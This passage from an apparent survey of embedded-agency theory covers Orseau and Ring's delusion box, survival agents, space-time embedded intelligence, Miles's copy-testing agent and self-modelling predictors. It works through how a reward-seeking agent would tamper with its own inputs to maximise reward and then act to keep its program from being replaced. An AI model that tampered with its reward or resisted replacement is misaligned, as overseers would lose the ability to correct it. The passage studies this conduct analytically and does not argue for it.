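Such predictions can change what the robot should do. Suppose a faulty virus scanner has a 5% chance at every step of replacing the robot's program with one that stands idle forever. If the robot ignores this and earns 1 per step, its value is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.9. If it spends a fifth of its time guarding its files, it earns only 0.8 per step but never loses its program, so its value is 8. A robot that left its program out of its model would expect a value of 10 without guarding, so it would see no reason to guard its files.

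Ring and Orseau also give their agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own inputs. They argue that a reward-seeking agent will use the box to set its reward to the maximum of 1 once it is confident enough that the box exists. If P is the probability the agent assigns to the box existing and m is the average reward it expects without the box, using the box is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most P × m + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − m), which is about 71% if m is 0.6.

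After that, the agent has nothing to gain from the world and can lose its reward only if something replaces its program. Ring and Orseau compare it with a "survival agent", whose utility is 1 as long as its code is identical to the original, and conclude that the optimal versions of the two behave identically. Their argument covers only a simple case, in which the only possible replacement is a program that always does the same thing and the agent can still see the true state of the world while using the box. They suggest that the conclusion holds more widely, which seems plausible for agents that can tamper with their reward that easily.

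The survival agent may also learn less. Suppose a door is connected to the scanner, so that opening it deletes the agent's program for one step. Once the agent believes this strongly enough, it never opens the door again, so it will not find out if someone later disconnects the scanner.

An environment that can write to the agent's program can probably write to its memory too. Orseau and Ring (2012) show in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that in some environments of this kind an agent can be optimal only if it acts at random. To see why randomness can help, suppose one of two corridors is blocked, and a robot returns from every failed attempt with its memory erased. A robot with a fixed rule might try the blocked corridor forever, while one that tosses a coin gets through in two attempts on average.

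### The best first program

These models still leave the device that runs the agent's program outside the world. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) brings it inside in stages. The paper starts with a program that must produce its action and its successor within fixed limits on computing steps and memory. If the program fails, default values take their place. The paper then moves the program and its memory into the environment, which can change both. In the final stage, the environment also runs the program.

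This last step makes a separate time limit unnecessary, because the environment determines how much of the program runs before the next thing happens. The only limit still needed is a maximum length of l bits for the first program, since the best one might otherwise be infinitely long. This maximum represents the amount of code the programmers are prepared to write. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard points out that this limit is also unnecessary if the environment is finite.

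Let π₁ be the first program, and let π₂, π₃ and so on be whatever the environment puts in its place at later steps. Each of these includes the agent's memory and anything the environment has written there, so the model needs no separate actions and observations. The optimal program is

π* = the program π₁ of at most l bits with the highest V(π₁),

where

V(π₁ … πₜ) = expected value of [γₜ₊₁ × u(π₁ … πₜ₊₁) + V(π₁ … πₜ₊₁)].

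Here γₜ₊₁ is the weight of the next step, and ρ gives the probability of each possible πₜ₊₁ after the programs so far.

Suppose the building's computer runs the delivery robot's program. A simple route planner decides within one step and earns 1 per step, which is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. A stronger planner earns 1.5 per decision but takes two steps to decide, so it is worth 0.9 × 1.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 7.1. The simple planner is therefore the better first program. On a computer twice as fast, the stronger planner would decide at every step and be worth 15. The definition accounts for computing time because ρ includes the speed of the computer.

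No program is best in every environment. Orseau and Ring observe that for any agent, some environment always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. The best program therefore depends on ρ, and they concede that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". Hibbard adds that the framework has no procedure for learning ρ, because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. The framework defines the best program precisely but gives a programmer very little help in finding it.

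Like the formula for the robot whose whole program was part of its state, the formula for V contains an expected value but no maximum. The only maximum is over π₁, before anything has happened. Orseau and Ring conclude that "genuine choice is exercised only by those processes" that define the first program, such as its programmers. In the example, whoever installs the software, not the robot, chooses between the two planners, and the computer then runs the result.

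They also note that the programmers are part of the environment. If the model includes the programmers' brains, the choice of π₁ is also just a consequence of how the world began, and the maximum describes only what an outside observer would have preferred. So where the choice seems to happen depends on how much of the world the state includes.

The agent's boundary becomes unclear for the same reason. Orseau and Ring imagine an agent in Conway's Game of Life that starts as a square of cells and scores 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may destroy the heart. A good first program might move the heart out of the way, and after a while the agent would no longer be in its original cells. The later symbols π₂, π₃ and so on then only mark the part of the world that the utility function depends on. The utility function itself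 doesn't have to be stored anywhere in the agent.

### An agent that tries changes on a copy

In Miles's thesis, the agent is part of the environment but still has distinct parts, namely a set of actions, a set of sensors and a "brain". At each step, the brain takes in the reward and the sensor readings, and outputs an action and a new brain. A transition function then updates the world. It may also change any agent's brain, actions or sensors, and create or delete agents. This one model covers all four targets, since the actions and sensors belong to the body and the brain contains the parameters, the learning rule and the policy.

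Miles tested the model on a version of the whisky grid without episodes. In the original, the effect of the whisky ended with the episode. In this version, a drink permanently raises the share of random moves to 90%, so an agent learning by trial and error would discover the harm too late to undo it. Miles's algorithm, just-copy-it, instead creates a copy of the agent, lets the copy drink, and tracks its reward for a fixed period (1,000 steps by default). It then deletes the copy and accepts the change only if the copy earned more than the original had.

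Over runs of 20,000 steps, just-copy-it did much better than ordinary Q-learning, although in one run the copy happened to earn more after drinking and the agent drank too. Miles then added a cup of coffee that undoes the whisky and a bar of soap that erases everything the agent has learned. With only whisky and coffee, Q-learning learned to drink the coffee and avoid the whisky. It couldn't learn to avoid the soap, because each contact erased what it had learned. The copying agent kept its own memory and learned to avoid the soap.

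The agent also used copies to test changes to its body. It accepted longer legs and one improved camera, but it consistently refused a camera with a much wider view. This camera produced so many different images that the copy couldn't learn to use them within the trial. A longer trial might have reversed the decision, as with the robot that needs too much practice to benefit from legs.

The comparison with Q-learning is not quite even, because the copying agent has sensors that show which cells would modify it and can make and delete copies. The method would fail if a change's harm appeared only after the trial, or if the soap could erase the watching agent's memory.

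Viewed from outside, every run is a Markov chain. The starting brain, the grid layout and the random draws determine whether the agent drinks. But the agent still compares two average rewards, and it would have acted differently if the comparison had come out differently.

### Deliberating from inside

That comparison suggests a reply to the worry that an agent inside the world has nothing to decide. The agent's decision procedure is one of the processes that the world runs. A chess program's move also follows from its code and the position, but the program plays that move because its search rated it highest. Removing the maximum from the formula for V removed a chooser outside the world. A program inside the world can still calculate a maximum, provided it has a model in which it could take different actions.

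*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* sets out what such a model could look like. The agent considers many possible "universes", each of which gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as for what it perceives. Weighted together, they provide two sets of predictions:

- a self-model: the probability of each next action, given the history
- an environment model: the probability of each next perception, given the history and the action.

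To plan, the agent replaces its self-model with each candidate policy in turn, keeping the environment model, and picks the candidate with the highest value.

The method works only if the model gives every action a probability above zero, a condition called a "grain of uncertainty" in the paper. If the model is certain that the robot will go left, it can't predict what the robot would see if it went right, because that prediction is conditional on an event with zero probability.

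The model must also connect the agent's program with anything that depends on it. Suppose the robot faces Newcomb's boxes after the prediction and doesn't know which program it has. It gives equal weight to two universes. In one, its program takes one box and the closed box is full. In the other, its program takes both and the closed box is empty. To keep every action possible, each program does the opposite 1% of the time. If the robot takes one box, there is a 99% chance it is in the first universe, where the closed box is full. If it takes both, that chance is 1%.

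| How the robot reasons | Closed box alone | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Its action is evidence about the universe it is in | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| Its action is not evidence | 500,000 | 501,000 |

The upper row follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news, and the lower row follows causal decision theory. The framework uses evidential reasoning partly because it allows more cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent, for example, an agent's cooperation is evidence that its copy will cooperate too. Another reason is that today's foundation models also predict using conditional probabilities.

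The robot's advantage in the upper row depends on its ignorance about itself. If it becomes more than about 99.999% sure that it has the one-boxing program, it will regard taking both boxes as a slip by a one-boxer and still expect the closed box to be full. Taking both boxes then looks slightly better, by an amount that approaches 1,000 as the robot becomes certain. A robot that knows its own program this well can therefore reason its way to taking both boxes, and a predictor that read this reasoning in the program would leave the closed box empty. Evidential reasoning after the prediction is thus a less reliable way to get the million than a lasting rewrite before it.

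To predict itself accurately, an agent must include the universe it lives in, with itself in it, among those it considers. This condition is called a "grain of truth", and when it holds, the agent's predictions come to match the truth. The condition is hard to meet when two agents predict each other, because adding one agent's best policy to the possibilities the other considers can change the other's best policy, which the first agent must then consider in turn. The paper proves that some universal predictor can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. This predictor is a theoretical ideal that no one could run as a program.

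A real agent has to fit its self-model into limited memory. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the size of an embedded agent's internal state limits which sequences of inputs and outputs it can produce. For example, a deterministic robot with three bits of internal state has only eight possible states. If it receives the same input every morning, it must return to an earlier state within eight steps and then repeat itself, so it can't go left for ten mornings and then right on the eleventh.

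Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting, called interactivity. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that does so given its past behaviour. An agent that always goes left scores low because its behaviour is so simple, and one that follows coin tosses scores low because its past doesn't help predict its future. The highest interactivity an agent can reach depends on its capacity. Shortest programs can't be computed in general, so the researchers used prediction errors instead in an experiment with networks that received only their own outputs as input. Networks made of purely linear layers kept up their interactivity, and more so with more layers, while the interactivity of a standard nonlinear network collapsed. So even an agent with no outside world can fail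 to keep its behaviour both varied and predictable from its past.

An agent can store its own program despite the memory limit, as the Gödel machine does, but using that program as a self-model is harder. If the robot predicted its decision by simulating its whole decision procedure, the simulation would include another simulation, and so on, and it would never decide. It needs a prediction that takes less computation. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* proposes agents that learn models of their own calculations of future value. A robot could likewise learn from its records that it tends to overestimate the value of new routes by a fifth, without rerunning the calculations behind each estimate.

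If the environment can overwrite the agent's program, its self-model must also predict how possible replacement programs would act. The agent again needs the right amount of trust in its successors, a problem that Fallenstein and Soares study in a model similar to Orseau and Ring's.
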